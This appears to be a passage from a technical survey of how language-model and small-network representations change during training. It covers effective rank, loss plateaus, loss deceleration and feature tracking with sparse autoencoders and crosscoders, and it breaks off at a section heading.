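CKA gave an incomplete picture even of the first layer. It stayed high throughout training, which suggests that little changed. Sharon and Dar trained a separate linear probe on the layer at many points during training and measured how often pairs of probes gave the same answer on about 1.25 million artificial images. This agreement varied much more than CKA did, and by the end of training the layer could again differ from its random initial state.

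## How the number of dimensions in use rises and falls

CKA and neighbour overlap compare the detailed arrangement of inputs. The number of dimensions a representation uses is a much cruder description. A layer of a language model may have thousands of neurons while its activations vary almost entirely along a few dozen directions. In language models, even this coarse property is hard to forecast from its recent trend, because it falls, rises and falls again during pretraining.

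### Effective rank and the decay exponent

To measure the dimensions in use, researchers run many inputs through a checkpoint, subtract the average activation and find the directions along which the activations vary, from the largest to the smallest. Each direction has a singular value, which measures the spread along it. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

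$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with shares (0.5, 0.5) have an effective rank of 2. With shares (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38, because the second direction contributes little. The maximum effective rank is the width of the layer. Many papers call this measure RankMe.

Papers calculate the shares from different quantities. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use singular values. The main study of how effective rank changes over training, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring turns shares of (0.9, 0.1) into (0.988, 0.012) and lowers the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.07. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) warns that papers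 often confuse the two versions. In the intermediate layers of a healthy language model, a few enormous activations can keep the eigenvalue version near 1, while the singular-value version still has a usable range. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

Li and colleagues also measure how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. In language models, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the decay exponent (αReQ in their paper). With $\alpha=1$, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha=2$ it is a hundredth. A higher exponent means fewer dimensions in use. In a layer of width 1,000, the eigenvalue version of effective rank is about 180 with $\alpha=1$ and about 5 with $\alpha=2$. The exponent is better for comparing models of different sizes, because effective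 rank also depends on width. With $\alpha=1$, effective rank is about 180 at width 1,000 but about 40 at width 100.

Neither measure shows which directions are in use. Two checkpoints could both have an effective rank of 50 but share no directions, so even a perfect forecast of the final effective rank would not reveal the content of the final representation.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked both measures in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's representation of each passage's last token, which is the vector the model uses to predict the next token. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases.

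In the first phase, called "warmup", the effective rank collapses. This short phase coincides with the period when the developers gradually raise the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) from a low value. In the second, the "entropy-seeking" phase, the representation expands into many directions and the effective rank grows two- to threefold. In the third, the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates along the leading directions and the effective rank falls. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, and it held when the number of passages, their length or the source of the text changed.

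The models' abilities differed between phases. In samples shown by Li and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B at step 1,000, after 5 billion tokens, wrote grammatical openings and then repeated one word or phrase until it reached the length limit. They attribute these flaws to the warmup phase. At step 920,000, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, the model continued the same prompts with short, mostly coherent scenes.

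During the expansion, the models learned which words tend to follow short sequences of other words. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing each Pythia model's probabilities with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it. In 72% of cases, that stretch was four tokens or shorter. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked toward its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly during the compression.

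Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, most of the improvement came suddenly during the compression phase, at about the time the match with the lookup model stopped improving. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to use longer contexts during the compression phase. The lookup model's matches are so short that "longer" here may mean only the length of a whole question. The test formats could also explain part of the difference. A model with partial knowledge can often pick the right answer from four options long before it can produce that answer unaided, so a gradual gain in knowledge could look gradual on SciQ and sudden on TriviaQA.

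### A proposed cause

Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. One weight matrix turns each input into a representation, and a second turns the representation into a score for each class, where a class stands for a possible next token. The model trains on cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use. If the two parts start out balanced, they keep the same singular values throughout training, and each singular value $s_i$ grows at the rate

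$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=\eta\,e_i\,s_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_i$ measures how much of the remaining prediction error lies along that direction. At the start, the most common class contributes most to the error, so the model learns common tokens first. Large directions also attract more of whatever the model learns next.

This growth rule lowers the effective rank only when the largest directions also have the largest $e_i$. If every singular value grew by 10%, their shares would stay the same, and so would the effective rank. In the simulations, the rank fell late. The model first separated the common classes, then expanded along all its directions as its predictions for those classes became more confident. The rare classes began to separate only after that. Because the model had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to reuse existing directions for the rare ones, and it mostly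 used the largest.

Li and colleagues then removed the suspected causes one at a time. When all classes were equally common, the effective rank kept growing and compression never occurred. The same happened when the representation had almost as many dimensions as classes (three dimensions for four classes), and when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. Real language models meet all the conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer.

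These controls make the explanation plausible, but the model is linear, and its derivation assumes that learning from one example never changes the output for another, which Li and colleagues call unrealistic. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training language models of the same width with different vocabulary sizes and checking whether compression comes earlier or goes further when the vocabulary is larger. Even if the explanation is correct, it does not predict the step at which a particular run will switch from expansion to compression.

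### Why a line fitted to the rise fails

Suppose a run has an effective rank of 100 at step 2,000, 200 at step 12,000 and 150 at the final step, 143,000. These numbers are invented but follow the pattern that Li and colleagues describe. A straight line through the first two points predicts a final value of 1,510. A line fitted against the logarithm of the step number, which allows for slower change later in training, predicts about 340. Persistence, which assumes the latest value will not change, predicts 200 and is the closest of the three. A line fitted during the initial collapse would fall too low and soon reach zero.

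Persistence can also look better than it is, because its forecasts can be right by coincidence. In this example, the effective rank passes through its final value of 150 on its way up, so a forecast made at that step would be exactly right. The network's representations at that step could still be very different from the final ones.

A forecaster who knows about the three phases would expect the rise to end, and could perhaps watch for it to slow. But predicting the final value also requires knowing when the rank will start to fall and how far it will fall. Before the fall begins, the only evidence of its size comes from earlier runs.

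### Forecasting from an earlier run

The phases came in the same order in every size of Pythia and OLMo-2 that Li and colleagues examined. This supports a qualitative forecast that a new transformer trained in the usual way will go through collapse, expansion and then compression. It doesn't show that the phases come at similar times in different models. Li and colleagues plot the curves but don't list the step or token count at which each phase begins and ends in each model, or report how much these times vary. The only token count they give for a phase is 5 billion, about 0.13% of the way through OLMo-2 7B's training, when the model was still repeating itself.

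Song, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence of the shape for Pythia in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They measured how token representations vary within a long document, using the participation ratio, $(\operatorname{tr} C)^2/\operatorname{tr} C^2$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. The ratio equals $k$ when the variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. They also place a boundary between untrained and trained behaviour at steps 256 to 512, or about 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens. But this boundary concerns how representations change from one layer to the next, so it doesn't date any of the three phases. The spread in phase dates across model sizes and families therefore remains unknown.

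Agreement between the Pythia sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a data order. Li and colleagues note that they could not repeat the training runs with several seeds, so their error bars show only how much the measurements vary with the text used to make them, not how much they vary between runs. PolyPythias could provide the missing comparison between runs at small scale, since the smaller Pythia models also go through the three phases.

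An earlier run may also be too short to serve as a guide. OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression later in its training, and Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) state in a separate abstract of the same work that continued pretraining can add more such phases. A Pythia run is less than a tenth as long as OLMo 2's main stage, so it contains no information about these later phases. A forecast for OLMo-2 7B based on the Pythia pattern would have ended in a decline and missed the later rise.

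How the effective rank changes also depends on the starting weights. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to predict numerical time series. When they started from random weights, the effective rank averaged over layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. When they started from the weights the model had after learning language, it declined gradually from about 50 to about 27. The middle layers gained dimensions while the early and late ones lost them. A forecast for a run that starts from an existing model therefore needs, as its guide, an earlier run that also started from one.

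The level of effective rank also differs between architectures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Mamba, which has no attention, had a higher effective rank than a transformer of the same size in all but the final layers. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the effective rank dropped after each attention layer and recovered over the Mamba layers that followed.

Within transformers, however, earlier models can be a good guide to the final value even when they are little help in predicting the path to it. Song and colleagues measured eight finished models from five architecture families, with widths from 1,536 to 5,120. In the deeper half of their layers, token representations within a document typically varied along about 117 directions. On a measure that combines this number with how distinct different documents are, the models typically differed from their common average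 by the equivalent of a factor of about 1.2. Groups of untrained networks differed by factors of 2 to 25. A forecaster could therefore have predicted roughly 117 for a ninth model without looking at any of its checkpoints. This is probably a better forecast than any line fitted to the early part of the run, though it covers only what trained models have in common.

### After pretraining

The effective rank of a released model also depends on its post-training. Li and colleagues followed it through three stages in Tülu 3.1, a model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, raised the effective rank. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the response that people preferred in each pair, also raised it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether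 each answer is correct, lowered it. Within each stage, the change was steady and in one direction.

Li and colleagues link the rise under DPO to contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also tends to increase the number of dimensions in use. The DPO loss has the same mathematical form as a contrastive loss with one non-matching example per pair. They link the fall under RLVR to a narrower range of answers. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before RLVR when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. This fits the idea that RLVR makes good answers more likely while removing some unusual ones, although the experiment doesn't show that using fewer dimensions caused the loss of variety.

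To study supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one on a set of dialogues published by the AI company Anthropic. Later checkpoints did better on held-out dialogues from the same set, but stopped improving or got slightly worse on instructions from a different dataset, AlpacaFarm. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge which copy gave the better responses. The copies trained on Anthropic's dialogues won 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data. However, the AlpacaFarm copies may simply have gained more from longer pretraining, particularly as the test questions suited their training data. The effective rank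 rose with more pretraining over these checkpoints, so late pretraining did not simply compress this model either.

Lajoie and colleagues report that models respond best to supervised fine-tuning around the end of the first compression phase, well before they reach their best accuracy on factual questions. If this holds for other models, the end of that phase could help developers choose a checkpoint, but they could recognise it only after the effective rank had started to rise again.

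Whether the number of dimensions in use rises or falls in each stage may be easy to forecast, because the developer chooses the training methods in advance. So far the evidence comes from one sequence of stages applied to one model. Forecasting the final number would also require predicting the size of each change.

### How well the measures track accuracy

Li and colleagues computed, for each run, the correlation between accuracy on SciQ and each measure across that run's checkpoints:

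| Model | Decay exponent and accuracy | Effective rank and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.81 | −0.76 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.67 | −0.71 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.84 | −0.89 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.54 | −0.62 |

The correlations are fairly strong, and in every model accuracy was higher when fewer dimensions were in use. Li and colleagues describe the correlations as highly significant, with p-values between about 0.003 and 0.000000003. Those p-values correspond to samples of 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model and about 76 for OLMo-2, with every checkpoint treated as an independent observation. That treatment is badly wrong, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network.

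Quantities that drift over time often correlate without being related. For 20 independent pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a correlation of 0.7 would be very surprising. For two unrelated random walks, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a correlation of 0.7 is not unusual. Accuracy rises over almost any successful run, so anything else that mostly moves in one direction, including the step number, will correlate with it. The agreement among the six models adds little evidence of a real relationship, because all six share the same general trends.

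The sign of the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy also depends on which checkpoints are included. Accuracy improved during both the expansion and the compression, so it rose with effective rank during the expansion, but the correlation over the whole run was negative. A relationship fitted to the early checkpoints would therefore have the wrong sign for predicting final accuracy.

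A more direct experiment by Li and colleagues shows that accuracy can barely change when the effective rank changes a lot. They removed the ten largest directions from the final representations of Pythia-1B, and its SciQ accuracy went from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, about chance for four options. Removing the largest directions raises the effective rank because the remaining variance is more even. In the earlier example with width 1,000 and a decay exponent of 1, the effective rank would rise from about 180 to about 470. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that one should measure the whole spectrum instead of a few leading directions. But effective rank is very sensitive to those leading directions, and this experiment suggests that SciQ accuracy hardly depends on them.

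Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a similar gap between effective rank and the amount of information a layer carries. They trained autoencoders to compress each layer of Pythia and Mamba into a few dimensions and reconstruct it, then measured how much the reconstruction changed the model's predictions. At the same level of compression, the predictions of both models changed by similar amounts for every layer except Mamba's last, even though Mamba's effective rank was higher in most layers.

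Comparing separate runs avoids the problem of shared trends over time. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside their embeddings, trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. It finds that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final representation into a score for each token, is "predictive but not deterministic" of task performance. The models also differed in size, amount of data, batch size and learning rate, any of which could affect both rank and performance. Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds would test whether the rank itself, at a given step, predicts which run ends up more accurate.

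Spectral measures have done poorly as early warnings so far. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* describes a monitor that tracks several of them during further training of Qwen3-0.6B. It raises an alarm if they move too far in either direction, because some kinds of damage raise the rank and others lower it. In a pre-registered test, the monitor detected all three kinds of deliberate damage within 10 to 60 steps of its introduction. But in eight of nine cases, the loss on a held-out test showed the damage no later than the monitor did, and in the ninth the monitor was earlier by a single 10-step interval. It also raised false alarms on a healthy run that the researchers had not used to set its thresholds.

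## Whether representations settle before, with or after the loss

Developers record the loss throughout training, while measuring representations takes saved checkpoints and extra computation. However, the loss curve doesn't reliably show when representations have settled. Some networks form much of their final structure while the loss is still falling, and others reorganise while it barely changes. Networks that perform equally well can also differ internally.

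### A map that settles before the loss

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city by a random number and didn't include its coordinates. It contained only questions with their answers, for example that the distance between cities 865 and 4879 is 769. The seven types of question involved finding different quantities, including the angle formed by three cities and the compass direction from one city to another.

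Park tested whether the networks represented the cities' locations by training linear probes to predict each city's coordinates from the activations in layer 5 of 6. The probes eventually succeeded almost perfectly for six of the seven question types. Networks trained only on the seventh, whether two line segments cross, never learned to answer it. In a network trained on angles, the representations of nearby cities clustered together while the loss was on a plateau. A map then formed as the loss dropped, and the probe began to improve shortly before the network's answers did.

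After that, the map hardly changed. Park describes the representations as "essentially fixed" within about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. The learning rate fell linearly over the run and was still at about 85% of its peak at that point, so small weight updates alone do not explain why the map stopped changing.

The rest of the network still had plenty of room to improve. To answer a question about two cities, the network must combine their positions into a distance or an angle and write the result one digit at a time. The weights that do this can improve while the representation of each city stays the same.

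The map could also have become more accurate without looking different. Park's coordinates are ten times the longitude and latitude, so the world is 3,600 units wide. Moving a city by 36 units, or 1% of that width, would be invisible in a plot of thousands of cities but could change its distance to another city by up to 36 units. Park judged stability from such plots, which show only the directions of largest variation, and did not compute how similar the representations were to their final form over training. The plots are good evidence that the overall layout settled early, but they can't rule out continued small corrections.

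The date is also approximate because Park's plots show only six checkpoints from runs of about 328,000 steps. The third is at step 49,224, exactly 15% of the way through, and the fourth is at step 123,060.

A persistence forecast from the 15% checkpoint would still have been useful for networks trained on one type of question, because different seeds could produce noticeably different maps and an earlier run would not have shown which one to expect. Networks trained on two types varied less. The average CKA between seeds was at least 0.89 for every pair of types, so an earlier run would already have been a good guide to the layout.

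### Grokking and loss plateaus

Grokking is the best-known example of a network's internal structure changing while its training loss stays nearly flat. A network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed dataset and memorises it, which brings the training loss close to zero while accuracy on new examples stays low. Much later, accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, though the training loss barely changes.

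Researchers have looked for hidden progress measures, which track gradual internal changes that come before a jump in accuracy. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found such measures for a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. They first identified the circuit the finished network used to add numbers, then measured how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints. The circuit had been growing steadily while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Forecasting when the jump will happen is harder, partly because this kind of measure requires knowing the final circuit.

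Grokking depends on a dataset that the network can memorise. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied loss plateaus that occur without one. They trained their networks on new examples at every step, so the training and test losses were practically the same.

In their main task, a one-layer transformer received 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It had to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. If the input began 3, 5, 16, the output had to begin 3, 8, 4. The network quickly learned to copy the first number. The loss then stayed nearly flat before falling suddenly.

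To solve the task, the network has to attend to the two relevant numbers for each sum. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, and was already clearly rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

The task explains much of this gap. A network that represents neither number can only guess among 17 possible sums, which gives a loss of about 2.83. Representing one number rules out a single sum and lowers the loss to 2.77. Representing both lowers it to zero. A network could therefore learn half of what the task requires and remove only 2% of the loss.

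The representations also changed a lot during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, the hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, and the network mostly repeated the same number. As attention improved, the hidden states separated and the repetition declined. A persistence forecast made when the hidden states were most nearly parallel would have been badly wrong, even though the loss looked stable.

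Gopalani and Hu also tested whether attention caused the delay. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the network learned faster and the peak similarity fell to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. They then gave new networks some of the finished weights and trained the rest from scratch. Networks given the finished attention weights and embeddings had no significant plateau, but those given only the finished MLP or embeddings still did. This is strong evidence that slow learning in attention kept the loss high, at least in this small network.

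They found a similar collapse in large language models. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between last-layer states for different generated tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements confirm the collapse but do not show that the loss was flat at the time.

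Raw cosine similarity can also exaggerate a collapse, because hidden states that share a large component look almost parallel even when they differ in other directions. Li and colleagues' effective rank avoids this problem because it is computed after subtracting the average activation, and it also fell early in Pythia and OLMo-2. Together, the results suggest that the early collapse involves more than a shared component.

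### Equal accuracy with different internals

The loss can also fail to distinguish networks that reached the same performance by different routes. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

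Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates. Mutlu measured what remained of the training history as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, or a CKA of about 0.86.

Five pairs trained for longer. Their average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000, although by then their accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. The networks clearly had not become more alike, but with only five pairs the increase could be chance, and Mutlu does not claim that they kept moving apart.

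Networks with nearly equal accuracy still differed in their outputs. After 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks were wrong on 1.40% and 1.52% of the test images. If the networks in a pair never made a mistake on the same image, they would disagree on about 2.9% of images. They disagreed on 2.74%, so they seem to have shared very few mistakes. Some of the difference in their representations may therefore reflect real differences in what they had learned.

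Both networks still contained most of the information about the digits, though it was slightly easier to extract under one training order. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on one layer's activations. With 500 labelled images per digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point between the two orders. With only 50, the classifiers for one order were more accurate by 0.58 points.

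The main weakness is that Mutlu's controls include no baseline for ordinary variation. Two networks that learn the digits in the same order also drift apart if their batches differ during the early phases. Without such pairs, it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the digits. The effect also appeared when the two phases contained the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, with matched pairs averaging a score of 0.162.

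The choice of activation function may be part of the cause. The networks used ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and then passes back no gradient, so a unit that keeps outputting zero on the later data cannot adapt to it. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs. In a separate comparison of five pairs with each function, LeakyReLU lowered the average score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell for all five seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

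These results matter for forecasting mainly when an earlier run is used to predict a new network's representations. Even if the earlier run reached the same accuracy, it could predict them poorly, particularly if it was trained on its data in a different order. The score compares two networks with each other, so it doesn't show whether either had stopped changing, which requires following a single network over time.

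### Which training cases carry a prediction

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, followed single networks using an unusual description of their internal structure. Their small networks learned to predict the return from each of three actions in a given situation, from 500 training cases. At each checkpoint, Yan and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the last hidden layer to the known returns. The regression's prediction for a new situation $x$ and action $a$ is a weighted sum over the training cases:

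$$\hat Q(x,a)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,r_i(a).$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the return from action $a$ in case $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the weight of that case. The weights depend only on how the layer represents $x$ and the training cases. For each checkpoint, Yan and colleagues listed the 30 cases with the largest weights, positive or negative. They compared this list with the final one using the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Leask and colleagues used for their dictionaries.

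| Epoch | Training error | Overlap with final list | Approximate cases in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184.7 | 0.43 | 18 of 30 |
| 25 | 169.1 | 0.39 | 17 of 30 |
| 100 | 84.7 | 0.43 | 18 of 30 |
| 500 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 21 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 25 of 30 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 1 (the final list itself) | 30 of 30 |

By epoch 500 the error had fallen by 98.5%, and the rest of the curve would look flat on an ordinary plot. But 9 of the 30 leading cases had yet to change. The overlap was 0.43 after one epoch, and it had covered only about a fifth of the remaining distance to 1 by epoch 500 and about half by epoch 1,000.

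This measure has one advantage over CKA. With ordinary regression, rotating the layer's activations or stretching them along some directions leaves the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ exactly the same. (Yan and colleagues added a very small penalty to the regression, so in their case this holds only approximately.) The changing lists therefore suggest that the layer came to contain different features, not just that the features' relative sizes changed. But the cut-off at 30 can exaggerate small changes, as the error threshold for those dictionaries could.

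Yan and colleagues note that the regression reproduced the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.98 at epoch 500, before the list of leading cases became stable. This $R^2$ appears to compare the regression with the network at the same checkpoint. If so, it shows that the method worked at epoch 500, but not that the network's outputs had reached their final values. The training error later fell by another factor of about 20. The experiment therefore shows a large internal change during the last small part of the improvement in the outputs.

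### Many arrangements with the same loss

A network's loss depends only on its outputs, and many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. In the four-input example used earlier to explain CKA, suppose the output layer gives the second feature a weight of zero. Adding that feature then leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged, yet the CKA between the old and new representations is only 0.71.

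An unused feature may matter when someone later adapts the network to another task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that language models with nearly equal losses could differ in how well they adapted to other tasks. They generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum.

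Accuracy on other tasks kept improving with further training while the loss stayed about the same. In one example, a 41-million-parameter model learned from sentences generated by an artificial grammar, and the other task was to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure. The improvement also appeared with linear probes, which leave the model unchanged, so the representations themselves must have become more useful. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

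Liu and colleagues compared trained transformers with a hypothetical model that represents each sentence by the list of correct probabilities for its missing words. This model has the lowest possible loss by construction, but linear probes did better on the transformers' representations, so even perfect predictions don't guarantee the most useful representation.

They also suggest why representations might keep changing in a consistent direction after the loss has levelled off. Each batch is a random sample, which adds noise to the weight updates. When many settings of the weights give the same minimal loss, this noise gradually moves the network toward flatter ones, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Liu and colleagues proved this for plain SGD and found that flatter models did better on other tasks. However, they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the proof does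 not directly cover their experiments. The models' losses were also only nearly equal, so a small remaining improvement in loss could account for part of the gains on other tasks.

In real language models, by contrast, the loss is usually still falling slowly, and a tiny fall in the average can hide a large change. Suppose a new circuit raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 90% on one token in a thousand. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, which would be very hard to see on a typical training curve.

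### Loss deceleration

Large changes on many tokens can also cancel out. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied an abrupt slowdown that they call loss deceleration. They trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also analysed the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion. When they plotted the loss against the number of steps with logarithmic scales on both axes, each curve consisted of roughly two straight lines, the second much less steep. The bend came between steps 3,700 and 6,000. After it, the loss at step $T$ is approximately

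$$L(T)\approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d},$$

where $t_d$ is the step at the bend, $L_d$ is the loss there and $r_d$ is the steepness of the second line. For the 14-million-parameter model, $r_d$ was 0.013, so doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 0.9%. For OLMo-7B it was 0.053, and doubling lowers the loss by about 3.6%.

A curve of this kind looks flat on ordinary axes long before it stops falling. The OLMo-7B loss was 2.64 at the bend and 2.03 at the end. According to the formula, half of that drop would have happened by about step 45,000, less than a tenth of the way through the run, with the other half spread over the remaining steps.

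Mircea and colleagues then compared each token's loss at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. Around the slowdown, the average size of these changes, up or down, fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while the share that cancelled out rose from 50% to 95%. The net change in the average loss therefore shrank from about 0.375 to 0.025. A net change of 0.025 could occur, for example, if the loss fell by 0.525 on half of the tokens and rose by 0.475 on the other half.

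After the slowdown, a typical token's loss was changing about 20 times as much as the average loss. Mircea and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between examples, in which an update improves the predictions of some tokens and worsens others. Some of the movement may be temporary, because they found that the changes cancelled out less over longer intervals. But individual predictions had not settled when the loss curve began to flatten.

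These are changes in the outputs. Mircea and colleagues did not measure representations, so the changes could come mostly from the last layers while the lower ones stayed still. Park suggests that when the city map stops changing may be related to loss deceleration, which would mean the broad layout settles at about the time examples begin to conflict. The neighbourhoods in Pythia-1.4B were also largely in place by step 5,000, within the range of the slowdowns Mircea and colleagues found. But the models, data and batch sizes differed, so the similar step numbers are weak evidence of a connection. A better test would locate the bend in the loss curves of several Pythia sizes and check whether representations settle later in the models whose loss slows later.

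### What to infer from a flat curve

A flat loss curve shows that the network's average performance on the data used to compute the loss is not changing much, but the representations may still be changing. The flat curve alone therefore doesn't justify a persistence forecast, which predicts that the representations will stay as they are. That forecast can still be reasonable while the loss is falling, because the improvement may come from parts of the network that use a representation which has already settled.

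The level at which the loss flattens is more informative than the fact that it flattens. In the task of adding neighbouring numbers, a loss of 2.8 per sum is far above the achievable minimum of zero, so a forecaster could tell that the network had not found the solution and that its structure would probably change again. For a language model, the losses of comparable finished runs are a rough reference. If the loss levels off well above them, some structure is probably still missing. If it levels off close to them, there may be less left to learn, but the network can still rearrange the structure it already has.

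Testing whether representations are still changing while the loss is flat requires comparing two checkpoints from that stretch, such as steps 40,000 and 80,000 of a Pythia run. High similarity would be direct evidence that the structure had been stable over that interval, while low similarity would show that the persistence forecast had already failed once despite the flat loss.

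## Which features survive to the end of training

A layer can look nearly finished before many of its features have formed. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something specific, such as plural nouns or the start of a sentence. If researchers knew at step 1,000 of a Pythia run which features would last, they could begin interpreting the finished network with more than 99% of training still ahead. Stecher and colleagues' forecast, introduced above, is the most direct attempt to predict this. How good the forecast is depends on how one decides whether features at successive checkpoints are the same.

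### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Individual neurons make poor features because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that looks for better ones. It converts a layer's activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

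TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Together, these columns form the dictionary. Some SAEs replace TopK with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the feature activations to the training loss.

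Each feature has a firing pattern (the tokens on which it fires) and a direction. During training, either can change while the other stays the same.

A dictionary usually fits only the checkpoint it was trained on. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the final unembedding weights of Pythia-160M could not reconstruct those of early checkpoints. To follow a feature through training, researchers need either one dictionary that covers every checkpoint or a way of linking separate dictionaries.

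A crosscoder is a dictionary that covers them all. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once. If $a^{t}(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$ for token $x$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}W^{t}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{t}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{t}(x)=W^{t}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{t}_{\text{dec}},$$

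where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. All checkpoints share the feature activations $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its decoder vector there toward zero, so the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this by training linear probes to detect each feature in each checkpoint's activations. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

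### What each tracking method builds in

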